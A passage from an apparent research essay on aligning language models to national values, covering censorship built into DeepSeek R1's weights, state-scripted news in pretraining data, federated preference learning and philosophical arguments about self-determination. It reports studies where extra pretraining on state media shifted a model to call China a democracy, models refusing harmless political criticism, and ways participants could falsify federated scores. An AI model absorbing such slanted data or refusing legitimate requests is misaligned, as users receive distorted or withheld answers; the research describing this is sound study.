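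Other restrictions are in the model's weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, report that DeepSeek R1 still censored its answers when they ran it privately from downloaded weights. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as unsafe. For 97% of these prompts, R1 skipped its usual visible reasoning and gave a standard positive statement about China. For the rest, it refused to answer.

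The researchers kept only prompts that triggered censorship, so their collection can't show how often R1 censors ordinary political questions. It also can't show how much censorship DeepSeek's own service adds. They would need to put the same unselected questions to both versions to measure that.

R1's standard statements also make filters harder to identify from outside. Noels and colleagues treated error messages and identical refusals as signs of a filter, and more varied refusals as signs of fine-tuning. But R1 gave formulaic answers without any service filter, so repeated wording alone doesn't prove that a filter exists. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that outsiders can't distinguish the model's behavior from the filter's when a company keeps the weights private.

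#### What the model knows but doesn't say

Missing knowledge doesn't explain most of the refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's visible reasoning and its final answers differed most on politically sensitive prompts, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or called for mobilisation. Independent groups have fine-tuned R1 on factual answers it used to suppress. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, this reduced political refusals while preserving the model's reasoning ability.

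Liu and colleagues tested knowledge in another way, by asking Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four models correctly labelled political criticism as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time. But the Chinese models refused 42% of requests to help with criticism of the government that involved no organising, even though they could tell criticism from organising.

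These results suggest that many refusals come from fine-tuning or filters. Asking Chinese base models and their finished chat versions the same political questions would test this more directly. Even then, researchers couldn't tell from the answers alone whether annotators had preferred refusals or the company had written them into its example answers.

#### The same question in two languages

Models often give more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Yang and colleagues' study, Chinese prompts raised the share of state-aligned answers from 5.9% to 16.0%, with increases in all nine models, including the American Llama and the French Pixtral. Chinese content rules are unlikely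 to be the direct cause in those two models, so the Chinese text in their training data is a better explanation.

Training text can't explain everything, though. Pan and Xu found that refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English for the same model than between Chinese and American models. Counting only refusals can mislead, because a model may avoid a question differently in each language. In Liu and colleagues' study, Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by suggesting official channels, but only 2% in English.

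Noels and colleagues cite work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, the mainland's script, but not in Traditional Chinese, which is standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Both scripts represent much the same spoken language, and censored mainland text is a plausible cause of the difference. But training on mainland news can also change a model's answers in Traditional Chinese.

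#### State media in the training text

The best evidence on pretraining comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, around 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by blocking those sites.

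To test the effect of state-scripted news, researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an American model that had seen little Chinese text. They used three kinds of text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary Chinese web pages. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

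When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The model given extra pretraining on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy, even though the researchers had given the models ordinary English fine-tuning after that pretraining.

Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese version about half the time, as expected by chance. The same tendency appeared in GPT-4o and two Claude models when a language model judged the answers.

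The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models' answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than their answers in English. This is a correlation, and other differences between countries could contribute to it.

Some American models may also treat foreign leaders unequally. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) describes research in which the models often refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised leaders of democracies. Fortune (2026) notes that the recent research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies.

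In a country where the state controls the news, an origin rule that requires more domestic text could therefore make a model more favourable to the government, even if the law never mentions values. Annotators who wanted balanced answers would then have to correct a slant the model had already learned.

#### Before and after a rule

There is little evidence on whether refusals rose because of the Interim Measures of August 2023. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model Pan and Xu tested that predated the measures, refused 10% of their questions. The three later Chinese models refused 32% to 60%, while American models changed little over the same period. The rules may have increased refusals, but these models come from different companies, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate.

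China's internet regulator has provided more direct evidence that enforcement changes how companies work. Its report on a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, says that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies improved their systems for blocking sensitive content. A change in a model's answers after the campaign could therefore come from either training data or filters. The regulator didn't publish models' answers from before and after the campaign.

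### Do the effects reach wider moral values?

The political effects seem fairly narrow. Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 3.5% of the time on Yang and colleagues' less sensitive images, compared with 18.4% on the sensitive ones. In the comparison of 20 models on moral questions, Chinese models were only slightly closer to Chinese respondents than American models were. That study included models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and Liu and colleagues tested later models from the same three companies. A company can apparently make its model refuse to help with a petition in Shanghai while its answers about divorce stay close to those of Americans.

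The two studies used different versions, so this comparison is only approximate. Researchers could check it by asking one model both political and family questions, then repeating the test after the company tightens its political restrictions.

Other governments' demands could have broader effects. The American order's examples concern race and gender, which come up in ordinary moral disagreements more often than the status of Taiwan does. Russia's planned test of traditional values could also affect family advice, but its rules are still in draft, so there is no effect on Russian models to measure yet.

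## Can a model learn from people whose data may not leave their country?

Transfer rules can keep people's ratings inside a country, but a foreign developer doesn't always need the ratings themselves. It could instead use calculations a local organisation makes from them, a dataset a national body collects and publishes, or published survey results.

### Training without moving the data

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with whoever holds it. Applied to countries, the usual method would work like this:

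1. A central developer sends the current model to an organisation in each country.
2. Each organisation trains its copy on local preference data.
3. It sends back the changed weights (the update), but no prompts, responses or ratings.
4. The developer averages the weights and sends out the result for another round.

The average usually weights each country by how much data it has, so a country with 90,000 comparisons would count nine times as much as one with 10,000.

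*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early application of federated learning to RLHF, treats each user as a separate participant. The users' devices jointly train a selector, a small model that picks the better of two responses. The developer uses the selector to label responses from its own language model, then trains the language model on those labels with DPO. In a second version, users with similar preferences share a selector, and the selectors decide by majority vote. This makes it harder for the language model to exploit the quirks of one selector, but a minority's selector can lose every vote.

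Keeping the data apart doesn't necessarily make the model worse. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a small model to predict how different groups answer survey questions. The federated version matched the answers of groups left out of training about 4% better than a version trained on all the data in one place. It also needed 46% fewer rounds, but each round included six passes through the local data instead of one, so it didn't necessarily need less computing.

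Countries can also send out scores instead of weights. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tests a method in which the developer sends its model's responses to each group. A local reward model scores them, and the developer combines the scores into a single reward for ordinary RLHF. The local organisations don't need to train a large language model, but the developer has to decide how to combine scores that conflict.

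### Averaging or protecting the worst-off country

Suppose a model is choosing between two answers to the question about the job abroad. One tells the user to take the job, and the other suggests trying it for a year. Reward models in three invented countries score both answers from 0 to 1.

| | Take the job | Try it for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Country D | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Country E | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Country F | 0.1 | 0.4 |
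| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A developer who averages the scores trains the model to recommend the job, while one who uses only the lowest score, to protect the worst-off country, trains it to suggest the trial year.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) proposes a compromise that gives more weight to countries whose scores have been low so far. A country's weight is proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1), where h is a running average of its past scores. If h is 0.8 for D, 0.7 for E and 0.5 for F, the weights are about 4%, 11% and 84%. The trial year wins again, but D and E keep some influence. When all the countries' scores are nearly equal, the method reduces to plain averaging.

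The researchers tested the three rules on survey questions from many countries. In one task, the model had to rank the possible answers from most to least popular. The table shows the lowest score for any country, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model | Before training | Average | Lowest score | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
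| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

With Gemma, averaging left the worst-off country with a poorer match than it had before any training. Adaptive weights did best for all three models. But they did worse than averaging in the same team's 2025 study, which used a slightly different version. There, the worst-off country scored 0.45 with adaptive weights and 0.47 with averaging. The lowest-score rule doesn't always protect the worst-off country either. When the task was to predict the share of people choosing each answer, Gemma's worst-off country scored 0.808 with that rule and 0.812 with averaging.

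These experiments test an easier problem than the real one. The prompts don't name a country, so the model gives everyone the same answer, which can satisfy all the countries only where their opinions are similar. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that this survey data may be relatively easy to reconcile. The "private" data was also already public, and each run of the 2026 study used a single machine.

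With real governments involved, the developer would have to trust scores that it couldn't check. If the organisation in Country D reported 0 for the trial year, the lowest-score rule would recommend the job instead. Country F could manipulate the average in a similar way by reporting 0 for the job and 1 for the trial year. The trial year would then win by 0.70 to 0.57.

### When countries want opposite answers

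*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that merging conflicting preferences into one model gives a suboptimal result. But a merged model can still be a useful starting point for local models.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 40 participants in four equal groups that disagreed about whether answers should be elementary or PhD-level and whether they should be humorous. The averaged reward model predicted participants' choices 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. After ten steps of further training on each participant's own data, its accuracy rose to 93.5%. After the same extra training, separate models for each group reached 91.5%, and a model trained on the pooled data reached 52.2%.

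Kim and colleagues' explanation is that averaging cancels the conflicting preferences but keeps the participants' shared ability to tell a humorous answer from a serious one. Each participant then only has to learn which kind it prefers. Countries might likewise jointly train a model to distinguish religious from secular advice, then each decide at home which to reward. Moral disagreements rarely divide as neatly as the four groups in this study, though, and its model had only half a billion parameters.

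The benefit also weakened when the groups were unequal in size. The shared model leaned towards the larger groups, and smaller ones adapted more slowly. Kim and colleagues address this by drawing participants evenly from each group during training. The usual practice of weighting by the amount of data would instead favour countries that can afford to collect more.

Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, keep the national part of the model separate from the start. Participants share a base model, and each adds a small private set of weights for its own preferences. This design was competitive with ordinary federated DPO in accuracy on participants' preferences, so the evidence for it is still modest.

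### What updates and scores can reveal

An update depends on the data it was computed from, even though it doesn't contain a copy of that data. Since 2019, researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from an update, especially one computed from only a few examples. An attacker may also be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Srewa and colleagues themselves warn that shared parameters can expose sensitive information.

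Scores can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose ten people give a response an average score of 0.60, and after one of them leaves, the average is 0.65. The total has fallen from 6.00 to 5.85, so the person who left must have given it 0.15. An average over thousands of people hides each person's score much better, which makes a national organisation a safer participant than a single phone. Developers can also add random noise to updates, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat, or use encryption that reveals only the sum of the updates.

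Whether the law treats an update as personal data depends on how easily someone could identify a person from it. In a December 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify people from it or extract their data by querying it. The opinion was about models, but an update is also a set of weights, so the same test would probably apply.

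China restricts exports of "important" data even if it identifies nobody, and the American rule on bulk data covers the kinds of data it lists even after a company has anonymised or encrypted them. Neither country's rules make clear whether model weights trained on such data count as the data itself.

### Collecting preferences at home and publishing them

A government can avoid these questions by publishing preference data that anyone may download. France does this with compar:IA, a free website run by its culture ministry and its digital agency. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site then names the models.

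Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between its launch in October 2024 and 7 February 2026. About 89% of the data was in French. The vote figure seems to include reactions to single messages, because in June the counter on the French Ministry of Culture's site stood at only 226,277. The public files were smaller still, with about 410,000 conversations, 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions listed in the ministry's *Jeux de données compar:IA*.

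Before publication, a language model checks each conversation for personal data, and the team removes the whole conversation if the model finds any. This excludes about 5% of conversations. The team publishes the rest under Etalab 2.0, the French government's standard open licence.

Despite the licence, developers may not train on responses from proprietary models or from some open ones. A vote is of little use for preference training without the two responses it compares. Of the 104 models on the site in February, 29 were proprietary. If the site paired models evenly at random, about 52% of pairs would contain no proprietary model, and the limits on some open models would reduce the usable share further.

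Nobody knows how well the voters represent France. The site doesn't require an account or collect voters' age, occupation or location, so a voter could be in Dakar or Montreal. Participation is voluntary and attracts people already interested in AI. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science, technology and education account for 32% of prompt topics. People may also withhold the private questions on which national values would matter most, such as whether to move away from an ageing parent, because the site may publish any prompt.

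The ministry has begun pilots in Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark, but the countries have yet to agree on how to govern the shared project.

#### A smaller dataset from Indonesia

For *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) recruited a few native speakers. Indonesian writers produced 522 prompts. Two groups of annotators then rated five responses to each prompt for relevance and fluency and chose a favourite, which yielded 4,099 preference pairs.

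The two groups agreed almost perfectly on relevance (Krippendorff's alpha 0.965) and strongly on fluency (0.862). This is far more agreement than studies of values usually find, probably because the annotators were judging quality. The prompts include mathematics, programming and translation, so the dataset is better suited to teaching a model good Indonesian than Indonesian views on family or religion. The annotators also came from a narrow part of the population.

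The annotators could choose only among responses written by foreign models: Llama, two versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Aya. Three of these five models are proprietary, so if a restriction like compar:IA's applied here, only one pair of responses in ten would be free of it.

### Using survey results instead of individual feedback

Survey results are even easier to obtain. A published table might show that 60% of a country's people chose one answer and 40% another. The table contains no individual records, and a developer abroad can reward a model for matching those percentages. The federated experiments with survey questions worked this way in practice, because each country's "private" data consisted of such percentages.

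Percentages don't show which opinions are held by the same people. Suppose half of a country's people say religion is very important, and half say children should live near their parents. These could be the same people or two separate groups. A developer who wanted a model to advise religious users would need to know which. PLURAL avoided this problem by using individual respondents' records to convert survey answers into preferences.

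The results also cover only the questions that someone asked. Many countries had no data for many of the questions in Srewa and colleagues' collection, so the researchers filled the gaps with the PluralLLM predictor. An estimate for Egypt can therefore draw on patterns the predictor learned from other countries. The researchers used the same predictor to reward the model and measure its success, so an error in the predictor's estimate for Egypt could raise the model's score.

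Even a complete survey would share the main weakness of PLURAL's data, because no respondent reacted to a chatbot's answers.

### Which rules these methods satisfy

| Method | Transfer rules | China's mixing rule | China's annotator rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated updates or scores | Probably satisfied if they can't identify anyone | Hard to apply, because the developer can't see the foreign data | A local organiser can train and test annotators |
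| Open national dataset | Satisfied if the publisher removes personal data | Satisfied by adding enough domestic data | Anonymous volunteers would not qualify, but recruited annotators could |
| Published survey results | Satisfied by percentages that cover many people | Unclear if a model turns the results into training examples | Unclear, because nobody labels responses |

Federated learning addresses limits on exporting data, but not limits on collecting it. A company in Europe still needs a legal ground to train on people's posts or ratings, even if the data never leaves its servers. In China, a foreign laboratory might still have to work through a licensed survey institution. China's national standards also call for developers to sample and inspect data from each source, which a Chinese developer couldn't do if it received only model updates from abroad.

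On present evidence, a developer who wants to learn about values would do best with an open dataset that comes from a representative sample, uses prompts about personal decisions, and has a licence that lets others train on the responses. Neither compar:IA nor IndoPref meets all of these conditions.

None of the methods satisfies a rule that dictates a model's values, because such a rule applies whatever people prefer. A federated system could spread the rule's effects to other countries. If China's local scorer gave 0 to every answer that Chinese law forbids, a developer who tried to keep the lowest score among countries as high as possible would train the shared model to avoid those answers everywhere.

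## Is a country the right group to align a model to?

Value surveys, national datasets and laws on training data all group people by country. An alignment target is the set of values, principles or people that developers train a model to follow, and a country is a convenient one because it has a government, courts and survey results. But people who agree about what most Jordanians think can still disagree about whether a chatbot in Jordan should follow the majority view.

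### The case for national targets

Supporters of national targets can appeal to the United Nations' two human rights covenants of 1966, which say that all peoples have a right of self-determination, under which they "freely pursue their economic, social, and cultural development". In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, the philosopher Stilz (2015) argues that this right matters because people want to have shaped their institutions together, as "makers", as well as to be treated well by them, as "takers". On this account, most people would object to colonial rule even if it were good government that respected everyone's basic rights, because it would satisfy only the interest people have as takers.

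Giving the colony votes doesn't solve the problem either. Stilz imagines that in 2011 France annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave Libyans the same vote as French citizens. Libyans would still have a complaint, because they never agreed to share a state with France.

The argument partly applies to chatbots. A company in San Francisco could study Pakistan carefully and give people there excellent advice, but they would have no part in shaping its model. A worldwide vote on the model's values would repeat the Libyan problem, because other countries could always outvote Pakistan. But a chatbot doesn't govern anyone, so the analogy is weak for a private app and stronger for a model that a country uses in its schools, courts or welfare offices.

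In *National Self-Determination*, the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz derive the right to self-determination from the value of belonging to "encompassing groups", whose culture shapes much of their members' lives. This argument applies more directly to chatbots. If children learn from a chatbot how to mourn or speak to a grandparent, the chatbot affects the culture that makes membership valuable.

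In November 2026, Pakistan's information technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, asked, "Who is curating this reality for all of us?", according to Dunya News' *Foreign AI could threaten cultural, religious identity* (2026). She cited a comparison of chatbots' answers to the views of a young white man in California, and said that digital technology now makes it possible to shape people's thinking without controlling their schools.

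The evidence supports much of the complaint. Models from several countries lean towards secular and self-expression values, and *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) contrasts the roughly one thousand annotators behind typical preference data, mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, with users in more than 180 countries. But Chinese models, at least, answer moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people, so the evidence doesn't support the common assumption that a model takes on the values of the country that built it. Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, made this assumption when he said that ChatGPT and Russia's GigaChat have different understandings of good and evil, according to TASS's *Russia’s GigaChat, Western ChatGPT reflect divergent worldviews* (2024).

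National targets could also make someone answerable for a model's values. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes alignment from legitimacy, which concerns what gives someone the right to set a system's objectives and whether the people living under the system accept that authority. A company might match its model to Pakistani opinion perfectly and still lack this right. Nobody outside the company can vote on its instructions to annotators, whereas a parliament debates in public and voters can remove its members.

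Finally, good advice often depends on the country. Kazeev and Phan (2026) accept this in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, although they oppose training models on whatever a population prefers. A user who asks whether a contract is enforceable needs an answer under the right country's law. They also call it incompetent to give career advice that assumes individualism to someone who doesn't hold that value, or to ignore a culture's reliance on family in old age.

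None of these arguments requires a country to build its own model. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) defines sovereign models partly by training data that reflects a country's languages, culture and values, and counts some models derived from Meta's Llama 3 as sovereign. Qatar wants models that reflect its identity, and the Qatar Foundation has signed an agreement with the American company Scale AI to research AI ethics and Arabic culture, according to Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026), Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, advises countries to choose AI by what it can do rather than where it comes from.

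*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with governments' votes at the United Nations and found that a model from a domestic firm may not share its government's position. This mismatch is a fault in a model used to draft official statements, but can be an advantage in one used for independent analysis.

### A state is not its people

The analyst Anna Varfolomeeva argues in Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values”* (2026) that the values on Russia's official list moved to the centre of state ideology after December 2011, when tens of thousands of people in Moscow protested against election fraud. In 2014, Russia's military doctrine classed information that undermines patriotic traditions, particularly among the young, as a military threat. If Varfolomeeva is right, the government promoted these values partly to protect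 itself from its own citizens. Many Russians may sincerely hold them, but we can't infer that from a decree, or from a lack of public objection when the government imprisons critics.

Stilz's theory gives such a government little support because it requires institutions to protect basic rights, including the ability to form and express political opinions, and requires most citizens to affirm their shared political life. In legal scholarship, *Self-Determination, Human Rights, and the Nation-State* similarly describes a form of self-determination that involves a state's entire population, including its minorities, and links claims to it with a general entitlement to democracy.

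Free elections reduce this problem but don't remove it. In South Korea, 한겨레21's *소버린 AI 시대, 우리가 기억해야 할 것들* (2026) warns that patriotism and talk of international competition can hide the loss of data rights and of democratic control over AI.

A defender of national targets can reply that these are complaints about particular governments. Russians didn't elect OpenAI either, so a bad process at home doesn't give a foreign company the authority to choose. A model can also learn a country's values from a representative survey or a public website like France's, without a ministry choosing them. This reply is sound, and the self-determination argument does support national targets in general. But it gives little support to the best-known examples, China and Russia. They have gone furthest in naming values for models, and their citizens can't vote the people who chose those values out of office.

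### How a 60% majority gets nearly every answer

Suppose 60% of a country's people want a chatbot to recommend the job abroad and 40% want it to recommend staying near the parent. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the result from Slocum and colleagues implies that the trained model's odds of recommending the job abroad are 1.5 (60 to 40) raised to the power 1/β.

| β | Odds after training | How often the model gives the majority's answer |
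|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |
| 0.01 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | practically always |

At the low values of β that developers usually choose, a fully trained model would give the answer the 60% prefer almost every time. This matters most when the same people are in the minority on many questions. If the 40% are a religious minority, they could also get the majority's advice about work, marriage and children.

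*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) showed the effect in an experiment where 80% of simulated users wanted positive text and 20% wanted concise text. Ordinary training produced positive but wordy text. A method that protects the worst-off group produced text that was positive and concise. It could satisfy both groups because their preferences were compatible, unlike a preference for moving abroad and a preference for staying.

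Another remedy is proportional representation, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) pursues and which Slocum and colleagues' method can achieve in theory. The model would then recommend the job 60% of the time. If it picks at random for each user, people in the majority get the answer they want 60% of the time and people in the minority 40%. A proportional model represents the country as a whole better, but only 52% of users get the answer they want (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the model always follows the majority. For most personal questions, it would be better for the model to present both views or ask the user what matters to them.

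Defenders of national targets can point out that a global average also overrides the views of whole countries. A view that 60% of Jordanians hold may belong to a small minority worldwide, and a national target would protect it. This would benefit Jordan's majority, but a secular Jordanian may be better off with today's foreign default than with a model that reflects the views of most Jordanians.

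Stilz's argument also counts against aligning a national model to a single culture. Stilz rejects the nationalist theory that each culture should have its own state, because a government that favours one culture treats other citizens as if they had less of a stake in the country. Stilz thinks governments should instead recognise all the cultural groups on their territory, for example through bilingual schools. By the same reasoning, a national model should be able to answer from several of the country's traditions. Stilz adds that the argument for decolonisation may also apply to groups inside existing states, supporting autonomy for indigenous peoples and greater independence for Scotland or Quebec.

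### Communities that cross borders

HUMAIN (2025), a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presents its chatbot as "rooted in our own language, infrastructure, and values". It also says the chatbot is for more than 400 million Arabic speakers and 2 billion Muslims. Most of those people live outside Saudi Arabia, and they differ widely on matters such as alcohol and dress. More than 600 experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the underlying model, but HUMAIN doesn't say how it chose them or whether they came from the other countries it hopes to serve.

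Migrants raise the opposite problem, because they bring several communities together in one country. A Pakistani nurse in Manchester might write in Urdu, live under British law and follow a religious authority in Lahore. Developers would choose different default values for her depending on whether they went by her location, language or faith. The World Values Survey interviews residents, but in Qatar, where foreigners make up most of the population, a model of national values would differ greatly if developers surveyed only citizens.

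A chatbot could use a person's country for legal questions and her own statements for everything else, just as states already let a nurse in Britain keep her own religion while requiring her to obey British employment law. This approach works, but using it means accepting that nationality is a poor guide to people's values on religion and family, the subjects for which governments most often demand national values.

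### From what people value to what a model should do

Common values can be unjust. Kazeev and Phan cite a 2014 UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. They also cite World Values Survey results in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable. In Iraq, Lebanon, Jordan and Egypt, about nine in ten said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. In Europe, 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services.

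Some of these figures don't measure values. A Jordanian who says that connections decide who gets hired may be complaining, and so may a European who says the same about public services. Kazeev and Phan present the results as preferences that a model might copy, but only the questions about punishment and whether bribes are justifiable measure what people approve of. A developer who turned the other answers into preference data could teach a model to recommend practices that its users resent.

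Even a perfect measure of approval would leave a gap, which the philosopher David Hume identified in 1739. No set of facts about what is the case can establish what ought to be the case without a further premise about what ought to be. The argument for following a national majority therefore needs three steps:

1. Most people in the country want a chatbot to recommend staying near an ageing parent.
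2. A chatbot ought to recommend what most people in the user's country want it to.
3. So it ought to recommend staying.

A survey can show what people in a country value, but not whether a model should follow those values. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's point that "is" doesn't imply "ought" to preference data. An annotator who picks one response over another may be expressing a deep conviction, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice looks the same in every case. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal which choices should guide a model.

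This objection applies equally to a global average and to InstructGPT's 40 contractors, so it doesn't favour either over a country. Defenders of national targets can at least propose a people's right to govern itself as the missing premise. But a people with the right to decide can still decide wrongly. *Justice After Identity* (2026) sensibly concludes that preferences are evidence about how to align a model but not the final standard.

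Kazeev and Phan would limit what any population can choose. Their model pursues competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, and it must stay accurate, honest and lawful. Within these requirements, it adapts to local customs and to real trade-offs, such as the one between individual freedom and duty to family. Critics object that the requirements are a product of Western thought. Kazeev and Phan reply that each can be tested without relying on public opinion: accuracy against facts, competence by results, honesty against the model's own estimates, and lawfulness against predictable rules.

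The reply is convincing about accuracy, but their minimum commitments are too weak to rule out the cases they most want to exclude. They say these commitments would stop a model from endorsing caste segregation. Yet a model could state every fact correctly, follow predictable laws and still help a landlord who wanted tenants of one caste, if the law allowed it. To refuse, the model needs the moral premise that people have equal standing, and forecasts and benchmarks can't supply that premise. Stilz's requirement of minimal justice explicitly includes basic rights, and a defender of national targets can accept it without giving up the rest of the case.

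### Authority without relativism

The political claim behind the demand for national values is that a people has the right to decide certain matters for itself, even if it decides badly. This differs from moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on a culture and that no outside standard applies, although the demand often sounds relativist. Someone can think a neighbouring country's divorce law is unjust and also think their own government has no right to rewrite it.

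Relativism would weaken the political claim. If every moral rule held only within a culture, the right of self-determination would too, and Pakistan could not appeal to that right against a company whose own culture rejected it.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish a theoretical justification of a model's rules, which shows that the rules are correct, from a political one, which shows that the people affected had a say in them. Because reasonable people disagree about morality, and even about whether moral truths exist, a theoretical justification is seldom available, and democratic procedures are meant to make up for its absence. This argument starts from uncertainty about moral truth, so it doesn't depend on the relativist's claim that no moral truth exists beyond each culture.

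They then ask whether a model's values coerce anyone. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. If the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop, the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. It becomes coercive when everyone has to use that assistant. On this reasoning, several competing models with different values protect users from coercion even if nobody voted on any of them.

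This argument supports a country adding its own model to a market with a few similar foreign ones, but it counts against then banning the foreign models, because users could no longer switch to them. Russia's power to reserve some uses for approved models from March 2027 is a step toward such a ban. Khawaja's worry remains even in an open market, since a default can shape a teenager's opinions without forcing anything on them.

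Democratic procedures also have difficulties. Steingrüber and Baum point out that any fair vote depends on values, such as equality between voters, that some of those affected may reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to give a model much guidance.

### Other groups a model could follow

Steingrüber and Baum stress that RLHF and written constitutions are ways of putting values into a model. Either can be used to align a model to any group, but developers have to collect different data for each group.

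| Whose values | What developers would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Each person's own choices or stated values, kept over time | Privacy, and models that flatter their users |
| Religious or local communities | Judgements from members, and a way to establish who speaks for them | Dissenters inside the community |
| Language groups | Judgements from every country where people speak the language | Large countries outweigh small ones |
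| An elected assembly | Published principles, plus examples and tests based on them | Slow revision, and the majority's power over minorities |
| A randomly chosen panel of citizens | A fair draw, balanced information, time to deliberate and a record of dissent | Small groups may have no member |
| Everyone affected | Samples that include people who never use the model | No agreed list of who is affected |

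Using individual data avoids averaging altogether, and it would serve the nurse in Manchester best. But Kazeev and Phan note that people reward agreement more reliably than correction, so a model that learns only from its user's approval may confirm the user's mistakes. Individual alignment also requires a detailed record of each person's moral and religious views, which a government or an advertiser might want to see.

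Communities can correct for what a national sample misses if they keep some control over the data they supply. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that appeals to include every language can support an extractive use of people's data labour. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, offered a principle that would help when he said that national sovereignty means data belongs to those who generate it (PMIndia, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Taken literally, this means that data from Tamil or Santali speakers belongs to them rather than to the state or the company that records them.

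Panels give people time to hear arguments before they judge, which surveys and annotation tasks usually don't. But panels are small, so they can miss minorities entirely. If 100 people are chosen purely at random, there is about a 13% chance that none of them belongs to a group that makes up 2% of the population. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but then someone has to decide which groups get them.

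The widest option is to align a model to everyone it affects, including people missing from all the usual data. When someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad, their ageing parent has a lot at stake but never rates the answer. Developers could also ask a sample of parents to judge such advice. But for a model with users in 180 countries, it is unclear where the list of affected people ends, and a vote can't settle this because someone would first have to decide who can vote.

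These options can also be combined. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) describes a universal floor, local norms above it, and personal settings within both. For the job abroad, the model would take the rules on visas, pensions and care leave from the country, and follow local custom when raising a delicate family subject. The user would decide how much weight to give ambition or duty, and a national average would at most help the model guess which considerations to mention first.

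## Would nationally aligned models mean pluralism or fragmentation?

If every country aligned a model to its own people, the world's chatbots would probably give more varied advice than they do now. Supporters of national models call this pluralism, while critics fear fragmentation, in which models built for different countries share few norms, facts or safety standards. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because "pluralism" can mean many models that each give one view, or a single model that serves people with many views.

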